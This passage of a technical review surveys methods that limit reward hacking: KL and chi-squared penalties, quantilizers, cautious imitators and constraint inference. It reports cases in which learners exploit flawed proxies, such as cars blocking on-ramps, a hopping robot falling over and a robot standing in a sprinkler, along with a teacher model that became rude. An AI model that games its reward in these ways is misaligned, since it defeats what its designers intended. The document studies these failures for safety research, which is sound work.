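This experiment supports the claim that a reward-seeking learner can shift an imitator towards simple behaviour that humans wouldn't show, with little measured divergence from the original imitator. It doesn't test whether the divergence is small because the behaviour maximises reward, since silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment also used only one environment and a reward that was easy to exploit, and the resulting teacher was rude, which is far from catastrophic.

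#### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is to use the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* as the reference. This imitator keeps a set of models of the human that fit the recordings well, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a human for help.

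Suppose the road is closed and three models of the expert are equally plausible:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paved detour | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.6 |
| Cross the grass | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 0.4 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the probabilities from its plausible models of the expert, and a learner could then cross the grass every time with a divergence of 1.5 nats from the imitator. If the imitator uses the lowest of those probabilities instead, the learner can't cross the grass at all, because one plausible model gives the expert a probability of zero of doing so.

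If the set contains the true model of the human, the reference never gives an action more probability than the human would. The learner's KL divergence from the real human is then no larger than its divergence from the reference, which ordinary imitation does not guarantee. Designers can make it as likely as they want that the true model stays in the set by lowering the threshold for what counts as plausible, but this adds more models to the set and leads to more requests for help.

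Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible. A human also has to be available to help. The sum over time of the cubed probability of asking for help is finite, but the probability can still fall as slowly as $t^{-0.4}$, which is 0.4 per cent at the millionth step. The researchers also acknowledge that keeping a system away from radically inhuman behaviour could limit how far it surpasses humans.

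A later proposal, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), makes the learner cautious through its beliefs about reward. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the learner considers a very large negative reward possible. After a long period of high rewards, it becomes averse to new schemes.

### When the reference is too sure of itself

A neural network trained on demonstrations can make the opposite mistake and become more confident where it has no data. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found this in simulated robots, including a hand that opens a door. Their reference policies predicted a bell curve of actions, with an average and a spread. The spread was small near the expert's recorded runs, as it should be, but it collapsed almost to zero further away, where it should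 have grown.

Suppose the learner's average action differs from the reference's by 0.5, and the learner's own spread is 0.1. If the reference has a spread of 0.5, the KL divergence is about 1.6 nats. If the reference's spread is 0.01, the divergence is about 1,300 nats. The penalty then forces the learner to copy the reference's predicted action in the situations where that prediction is worst. The training signal also grows with the inverse square of the reference's spread, so training can become unstable as well as slow.

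Setting a minimum spread stops the penalty from becoming enormous, but the penalty still pulls the learner towards poor guesses. Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty increases away from its data. They report that this fixed the problem and clearly outperformed the best existing methods on walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

This remedy conflicts with Cohen and colleagues' advice. If a reference spreads its probability widely in unfamiliar situations, the learner incurs only a small penalty for trying new actions there. This helps when the reward is right, as it was in these robot tasks, but when the reward is a flawed proxy, it lets the learner exploit the flaws. How tightly a reference should constrain the learner in new situations therefore depends on how much the designers trust the reward.

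### Measuring where the learner ends up

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, ask when a penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement on the reference policy. They define reward hacking more strictly than this report has so far. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy visits, and a policy optimised for the proxy must earn less true reward than the reference policy. This definition excludes proxies that were never related to the goal and learners that improve only a little.

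In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is shorter total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Higher average speed goes with shorter commuting time when the self-driving cars behave like human drivers. But a learner trained on average speed blocks the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while the cars on the ramps never arrive. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation between speed and commuting time did not reflect that case.

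Penalising unusual actions can miss this kind of change because small differences at each step can add up. Suppose the reference moves a cart one square left or right with equal probability, and the learner moves it left 55 per cent of the time. The KL penalty is only 0.005 nats per step, but after 1,000 steps the learner's cart is on average 100 squares to the left, while the reference's cart is usually within about 60 squares of its start. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A learner that gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step takes similar actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

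They therefore compare occupancy measures, which include the situations the learner reaches. They also replace KL with the *chi-squared divergence*:

$$\chi^2(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_0(s,a)}-1\Big]$$

where $\rho_0$ is the reference's occupancy measure. If a learner spends all its time on something that takes up a thousandth of the reference's, the KL divergence is 6.9 and the chi-squared divergence is 999.

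Their main theorem measures gains over the reference in standard deviations of each reward under the reference. If the proxy and the true reward have correlation $r$, then

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

The square root is the most that the uncorrelated part of the proxy could have contributed to the proxy gain. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.5 and a divergence of 0.25, the true gain is at least $(0.5-0.3)/0.8=0.25$. If the learner needs a divergence of 1 to get the same proxy gain, the bound falls to −0.125, so an improvement is no longer guaranteed. The theorem also requires the learner to do only things that the reference sometimes does. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties based only on action probabilities cannot give a general guarantee of this kind.

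They tested the penalties in five environments. Besides traffic and glucose, these were a pandemic simulation whose proxy leaves out political costs, a chatbot with a small learned reward as the proxy and a larger one as the truth, and a grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The robot can stand in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better:

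| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action penalty, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action penalty, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy penalty, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as action | 6.86 |
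| Occupancy penalty, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as action | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the learner did worse than the reference in every setting. The evidence for comparing occupancy measures is strongest for glucose, where penalising actions gave no improvement but penalising occupancy recovered most of the possible gain. In traffic, both kinds of penalty worked, but a chi-squared version that compared only situations, without actions, did barely better than the reference. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the action and occupancy penalties are identical, and chi-squared's advantage over KL was smaller than the variation between KL runs.

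These results also show each penalty at the strength that scored best on the true reward, which a designer with only a proxy would not have. The theory gives a formula for the strength, but it depends on the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. The occupancy divergence also can't be computed directly in large environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a discriminator, and any difference the discriminator can't detect goes unpenalised.

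Their method still optimises one fixed proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains the learner to do well under the worst proxy that has the assumed correlation with the true reward. If designers know that the reward is a weighted sum of certain features, the method can use this to rule out some of the worst cases.

### Sampling from the best of the reference's behaviour

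Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* limits the learner without a penalty. It ranks the reference's possible actions by expected proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to how often the reference takes them. If the reference is an imitation of humans, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ takes an action from the best tenth of what the humans might have done. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

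Restricting the choice to a fraction $q$ makes any action at most $1/q$ times as likely as before, so expected harm also grows by a factor of at most $1/q$. If the reference's expected harm is 0.0001 and $q=0.01$, the quantilizer's is at most 0.01. This bound holds for any harm, including harms nobody described in advance. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee gets a higher expected proxy reward. Choosing the best of $n$ samples similarly makes any given harm at most $n$ times as likely. When Wiliński and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of 16 responses, flaws in their score could have made any kind of bad response at most 16 times as common.

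The other limits give much weaker protection against rare events. Suppose the reference causes some disaster once in a million runs, and designers set each limit just loose enough for the learner to keep to the better half of the reference's behaviour. If the proxy reward strongly favours the disaster, its probability can rise to:

| Limit | Highest probability of the disaster |
|---|---|
| Total variation distance of 0.5 | 50 per cent |
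| KL divergence of 0.69 nats | 6.8 per cent |
| Chi-squared divergence of 1 | 0.1 per cent |
| Quantilizer with $q=0.5$ | 0.0002 per cent |

A KL limit restricts the average log-ratio between the two policies, so the learner can keep the ratio low on most actions and still take one very unusual action. A quantilizer limits the ratio for every action separately.

The guarantee limits risk only relative to the reference, so it does not rule out harm from an imitator's mistakes. If humans would never cause a disaster but the imitator does so with probability 0.0001, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ could cause it 1 per cent of the time. The factor of $1/q$ also multiplies over repeated decisions. With $q=0.1$ at each of three steps, a harmful combination of actions can become 1,000 times as likely. Ranking complete runs avoids this, but the system then has to generate and compare many of them.

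The third weakness concerns what the proxy leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, treats true performance as the proxy reward plus a hidden reward. If the hidden reward averages at least $-k$ under the demonstrations and is never above $c$, a quantilizer's true performance can fall short of its proxy reward by at most

$$\frac{k}{q}+\frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

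If the proxy omits only harms, $c$ is zero and this is Taylor's bound. But suppose half of what people do has a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look harmless, but a quantilizer with $q=0.5$ might pick only from the harmful half and lose the full 100. If hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, a quantilizer has a guarantee, but either plain imitation or plain maximisation of the proxy has a better one. If neither is limited, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

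The protection also limits performance. With $q=0.01$, a brilliant plan that the reference would produce once in a million attempts appears at most once in 10,000. A small $q$ also leaves little training data when designers build a quantilizer by cloning only the best demonstrations, as Carey did, since the top 1 per cent of 380 recordings is about four.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxy rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for how far it leaned forward, and a reinforcement learner maximised this reward by falling over. The quantilizers beat the reinforcement learners on all three tasks. On the hopping task, the strictest quantilizer, with $q=0.01$, also did much better than plain imitation. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, including on video pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.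 Small samples and imperfect cloning can cancel the benefit of quantilizing, and the guarantee doesn't account for either.

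## Rare dangers and behaviour the experts never showed

All of these limits are based on how the experts, or an imitation of them, usually behave. Serious accidents are rare in that behaviour, so they contribute very little to an average distance, and the recordings may not contain any. Skilled drivers, for example, hardly ever crash, but one crash can outweigh thousands of good trips.

### How much room a small distance leaves

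Suppose expert drivers crash on 1 trip in 10,000, and the total variation distance between their trip outcomes and the learner's is 0.01. The learner may then crash on up to 1.01 per cent of trips, 101 times as often as the experts. If a driver loses 10,000 points for each crash, the experts lose an average of 1 point per trip to crashes, and this learner could lose 101. The distance guarantees that the learner crashes at most twice as often as the experts only if it is 0.0001 or less.

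The experts' accident rate is also hard to estimate from the recordings. If each trip independently ends in a crash with probability $p$, the chance of 1,000 trips without one is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5 per cent at a $p$ of about 0.003. A thousand accident-free demonstrations therefore only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 accident-free trips. Test drives have the same weakness. If the experts crash on 1 trip in 10,000, a learner that crashes ten times as often still has a 37 per cent chance of finishing 1,000 test trips without a crash.

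Averaging over situations also hides rare failures. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, prove that a learner earns nearly as much reward as the policy it copies if the KL divergence between them is small in every situation. Nobody can enforce this in every situation, so they minimise the average over recorded ones. They acknowledge that this can leave large differences in rarely visited situations, but consider it usually acceptable because the learner is unlikely to encounter those situations.

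Average divergence from the experts is a reasonable measure of ordinary performance but a poor measure of safety. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road at one decision in 100,000, and the experts brake 99 per cent of the time while the learner brakes half the time. The learner hits pedestrians 50 times as often as the experts, but this adds only about 0.000006 nats to the average divergence.

Distance in metres from a recorded human path can rank drivers wrongly, just as the transport distance did with the two delivery carts. Suppose a human driver passes a parked van with a gap of 60 centimetres, and the recording contains 80 positions. One learner stays a metre further from the van the whole way, on an otherwise empty road. Another follows the human path exactly except at two positions, where it swerves 70 centimetres towards the van and hits it. The safe learner is 1 metre from the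 human path on average, and the one that crashes is less than 2 centimetres from it. Its largest deviation, 70 centimetres, is also smaller than the safe learner's.

### Why something is missing from the recordings

A driver may never do something because it is dangerous, because there is no reason to do it, or because the chance never came up. For example, a set of recordings might contain no trips over a level crossing with the barriers down because the drivers avoided the danger, none into a certain cul-de-sac because they had no reason to go there, and none along a bypass because it opened after the recording ended. The drivers might have liked the bypass if it had been open.

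An ideal discriminator scores all three zero, as it did the grass and the detour, and a distance in metres ranks them only by how far they are from the recorded routes. While the usual road is open, a learner that treats everything unfamiliar as bad loses little more than the time it could have saved on the bypass. When the road closes, the learner has no more reason to avoid the crossing than the bypass.

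Physical limits also make it harder to tell why experts never showed a behaviour, as they did for the robot arm taught by joystick. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 kilometres per hour because of the law and never accelerates faster than 4 metres per second squared because of its engine's limits, though both limits look the same in the recordings.

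### Inferring prohibitions from rewards the experts declined

An expert who passed up a chance to earn more reward probably had a reason, and this clue can separate some of these cases. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* builds on this idea. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as inferring from demonstrations the implicit constraints that experts respect.

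*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but in the real world there is a lion on it, so the expert takes the upper one. The simulator has no lion, and a learner trained there to arrive quickly chooses the lower bridge. If the learner had noticed that the expert took the longer route, it could have concluded that it should avoid the lower bridge, without knowing why.

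Scobee and Sastry turn this into a calculation. They assume that, without any prohibition, an expert takes a route $\xi$ with probability proportional to $e^{R(\xi)}$, where $R$ is a known reward for the task. They then look for the set of prohibitions $C$ that makes the recorded trips most probable:

$$C^*=\arg\max_C P(\text{routes that } C \text{ rules out}), \qquad \text{where } C \text{ rules out no recorded trip}$$

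This is the probability before any prohibition applies. The best set of prohibitions therefore rules out the routes that the experts never took but, judging by the reward, would most likely have taken.

Suppose a van driver can take a school street in 4 minutes, a main road in 6 or a ring road in 9, and loses 1 point per minute. In all the recordings, the experts take the main road.

| Route | Minutes | Nothing prohibited | School street prohibited | School street and ring road prohibited |
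|---|---|---|---|---|
| School street | 4 | 87.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Main road | 6 | 11.8% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Ring road | 9 | 0.6% | 4.7% | 0 |

If no street is prohibited, the probability of ten trips in a row along the main road is less than one in a billion. Prohibiting the school street raises it to about 62 per cent, so the recordings are strong evidence that the school street is prohibited.

Prohibiting the ring road as well raises the probability of the recorded trips to 100 per cent, although the driver had no reason to go that way. Any prohibition that the recorded trips don't violate makes them at least as probable as before, so these methods need a preference for short lists of prohibitions. Scobee and Sastry add prohibitions one at a time, starting with the one that raises the probability most. Anwar and colleagues replace the list with a neural network that scores each pair of situation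 and action between 0 (prohibited) and 1 (allowed), and they penalise scores below 1. They train this network much as GAIL trains its discriminator, but the learner maximises the task reward, and the scores only restrict how it may do so.

These methods can infer prohibitions that don't exist and miss ones that do. If the school street charges a toll that the assumed reward leaves out, the method infers a prohibition where the driver was only saving money. If the ring road is prone to flash floods, a method that prefers short lists of prohibitions may leave it out because the driver was unlikely to go there anyway, which becomes dangerous when the next delivery is on the ring road. Scobee and Sastry note that their method can learn a constraint only if every recorded trip respects it, so one bad demonstration down the school street would make it look permitted even if it were really prohibited.

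*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes explicit the strong assumption that the reward is known. The assumption is strong because people use demonstrations largely when they can't write down the expert's objective. Anwar and colleagues answer that most objectives have the form "do this task while not doing these other things", and that the first half is often easy to write. This is fair for a delivery, where a designer can reward early arrival and let the method learn the prohibitions from the recordings. But the toll example shows that even a small gap in the reward can lead the method to infer a false prohibition.

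### Forty safe demonstrations

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) tested several of these ideas on four simulated tasks. A small robot or car had to reach goals, circle an area, press buttons or push an object while avoiding hazards. For each task they collected 40 human demonstrations by keyboard, none of which violated a safety rule, so the human's safety cost was zero. The table gives the average safety cost per run, with the task reward in brackets.

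| Task | Human's reward | Task reward only | GAIL-style imitation | Inferred constraints (VICRL) | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals | 11.4 | 49.2 (27.5) | 44.8 (7.2) | 63.0 (21.9) | 34.2 (5.3) |
| Circle | 24.3 | 392.2 (58.8) | 34.0 (11.9) | 5.5 (26.3) | 29.3 (27.1) |
| Press buttons | 14.1 | 299.3 (19.5) | 98.2 (0.1) | 34.7 (−14.1) | 70.1 (−3.8) |
| Push an object | 7.5 | 245.4 (1.5) | 88.0 (0.8) | 55.8 (−9.1) | 57.2 (−0.6) |

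On the goal task, a learner that imitated perfectly safe demonstrations was barely safer than one that ignored safety. On the other tasks, imitation reduced the cost by 64 to 91 per cent but never brought it close to the human's cost of zero. The imitator also earned less reward than the human on every task, so it didn't match the human closely enough to guarantee much.

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced VICRL, which infers a probability distribution over possible constraints instead of a single best guess. In these tests, its constraints on the goal task were too loose to help, and its cost was slightly above the 57 to 61 of unconstrained learners trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On the button task it erred the other way, keeping the cost low but failing at the task. It did best at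 circling, where the only rule was to stay inside a boundary. It was safer there than every other method and earned slightly more reward than the human.

Papadopoulos and Vouros trace such errors partly to judging whole runs at once. Anwar and colleagues score a run by multiplying the scores of its steps. A run of 100 steps that each score 0.99 gets only 0.37, so a learner can become too cautious. But a learner can also take a doubtful step, one that scores 0.5, if the task reward is very high.

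SafeQIL works step by step and doesn't infer constraints. A discriminator estimates how much each state resembles the recorded ones. The less a state resembles them, the more a penalty replaces the task reward. The method also discourages the learner from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than a recorded state chosen for comparison. The learner is then less likely to pursue a large reward far from the recordings, and if it has strayed, it still gains by returning.

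SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30 to 92 per cent compared with the learner that ignored safety. This is an improvement over imitation, but still far from the demonstrators' record. On the button task, its cost varied widely between the three training runs (mean 70, standard deviation 73), and its negative reward suggests that it hardly solved the task. SafeQIL uses the task reward as well as the demonstrations, but it still treats unfamiliar states as probably unsafe, so it can't distinguish the level crossing from the bypass. With only 40 clean runs per task, the demonstrators' own rate of unsafe runs could be as high as 7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

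### Adding examples of what to avoid

Collecting examples of behaviour that people consider unsafe is a more direct way to find out why a behaviour is missing from the demonstrations. Burnwal and colleagues suggest that such recordings often exist already, for example of drivers running red lights. Their method, OSIL, uses a small set of these *non-preferred* runs and a large set of ordinary runs, which all achieve the task well but vary in safety. None of the data have reward or cost labels.

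OSIL first trains a cost model that gives each pair of situation and action a number between 0 and 1. Write $C(\tau)$ for the discounted total over a run $\tau$. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the non-preferred run $\tau_N$ being the costlier of a pair:

$$P(\tau_N \text{ is worse than } \tau_U)=\frac{e^{C(\tau_N)}}{e^{C(\tau_N)}+e^{C(\tau_U)}}$$

where $\tau_U$ is an ordinary run. If the totals are 3 and 1, the probability is 88 per cent. A car that runs a red light also spends most of its trip driving normally, and the comparison helps the model find the difference, because normal driving appears in both sets. A second part of the training gives nearby moments of the same run similar internal representations.

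The learner then minimises both the ordinary behavioural cloning loss on the large set and the predicted long-term cost of its own actions. The first term teaches it the task, and the second discourages it from copying the unsafe behaviour in that set.

Burnwal and colleagues tested this on six simulated tasks, three with speed limits and three with hazards to avoid, using 50 non-preferred runs for each. Plain cloning on the large set earned high rewards but incurred high costs. They report that OSIL outperformed the best rival by nearly 2.8 times on average across the tasks. Its costs were comparable to those of a reference method trained with the true rewards and costs.

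OSIL's safety depended heavily on the bad examples. On the circling task, it declined gradually as the researchers cut the number of bad examples from 50 to 5. OSIL still beat its rivals when a fifth of them were mislabelled, but it got steadily worse with more mislabelling. In another test, the researchers included runs that had failed at the task among the bad examples, and no method learned a safe policy. They explain that a robot can fail in countless ways, such as standing still, going in circles or heading in any wrong direction, and a few examples can't cover them all.

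The researchers also drew the bad runs from the 30 per cent with the highest true cost, then removed the labels. A fleet operator would have to recognise dangerous trips without such labels. Red-light violations are easy to find, but near misses with a child behind a parked van are rarer and harder to spot. The rarest dangers are the most likely to be missing from the examples, and Burnwal and colleagues warn that a learner may fail to avoid bad behaviours that the examples leave out.

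### Comparisons from people with different goals

People who want different things often agree about what is dangerous. One driver may prefer the scenic route and another the fastest, but both want to avoid collisions. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) try to learn this shared preference from many users' choices between pairs of runs and apply it to a new task.

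In Lin and Brown's model, each user's reward is the sum of a personal reward for that user's own goal and a reward that all users share. The shared reward subtracts $K$ for each unsafe step. If the personal reward at each step is between $-m$ and $m$, two runs of $L$ steps can differ by at most $2Lm$ in personal reward. If $K$ is larger than that, every user prefers any safe run to any unsafe one. With $L = 100$ and $m = 1$, $K$ must exceed 200. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons then also ranks every safe run above every unsafe one.

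This reward model also learns the users' personal goals. If one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the model ranks all runs exactly as that group would. Adding the model to the reward for a new task then steers the learner towards that group's destination as well as away from danger.

Lin and Brown therefore avoid adding the rewards together. They infer which users have similar goals, train a policy for each group, and freeze these policies as skills. For a new task, they train a second policy to choose a skill at each moment, maximising only the task reward. Each skill should avoid what all users consider unsafe, so a combination of skills should too.

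The experiments used six simulated environments and a fixed dataset of past runs for training. In the table, a task reward of 1 matches that of a method given the true safety reward, and a cost of 1 matches that of a learner trained on the task reward alone.

| Method | Average task reward | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Given the true safety reward | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
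| Task reward plus one learned reward, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills learned from the crowd (two versions) | 0.92 to 0.93 | 0.02 to 0.03 |

When one group supplied ten times as many comparisons as the others, the skills' average results worsened by less than 0.02, while the results from adding the rewards together worsened by at least 0.1.

The comparisons add judgements of unsafe behaviour. The researchers built the dataset from both safe and unsafe learners, so users could reject runs that no expert would have recorded. But a program generated all the judgements from known rewards that included the shared penalty. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the method can extract a strong shared preference where one exists, but they don't show whether real people's choices contain one. Many drivers accept a little extra risk to save time, which a very large $K$ rules out.

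When the researchers flipped some of the verdicts at random, safety worsened while the task reward hardly changed. An operator who monitored only whether deliveries arrived would not notice the decline in safety.

### Worst-case bounds on a learned reward

Earlier work tried to detect unsafe learned rewards by measuring how uncertain those rewards were. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) started from 12 ranked demonstrations of Atari games. They sampled 200,000 candidate rewards instead of fitting one, and candidates that agreed better with the ranking appeared more often in the sample. Each candidate was a weighted sum of 64 features that a neural network had learned from the demonstrations, so it could score any policy using only that policy's feature totals.

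The usual estimate of a policy's quality is the average of the candidates' predictions. The 5th percentile is a pessimistic estimate, which 95 per cent of the predictions exceed.

| Game and policy | True score | Average prediction | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best partly trained player | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout, trained on a learned reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 |
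| Breakout, never releases the ball | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |

In Beam Rider, the average prediction favours a policy that does nothing. That policy survives for almost 100,000 steps, and many of the candidate reward functions apparently give a small reward for each step. The exploit is visible in the 5th percentile of the predictions, because some candidates that fit the rankings equally well predict a very bad result for this policy.

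In Breakout, the pessimistic estimate wrongly ranks a policy that never releases the ball above one that scores 401. Brown and colleagues suggest that the good policy looked risky because the best demonstration had scored only 32. No demonstrator had reached the upper layers of bricks, so the rankings didn't show whether hitting them was desirable. The estimate reflected how unfamiliar the behaviour was, which didn't establish whether it was bad. Adding one ranked run of each policy corrected the order, raising the good policy's estimate to 289.1 and lowering the idle one's to −13.5. As with OSIL, the correction came from human judgement about behaviour outside the original demonstrations.

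The 5th percentile is also taken over candidate rewards, not over trips. Each candidate scores a policy on its average features, so a car that crashes on 1 trip in 100 would score almost the same as one that never crashes, unless the candidate penalised crashes heavily. If none of the ranked trips contained a crash, the rankings would do little to favour candidates with a heavy crash penalty.
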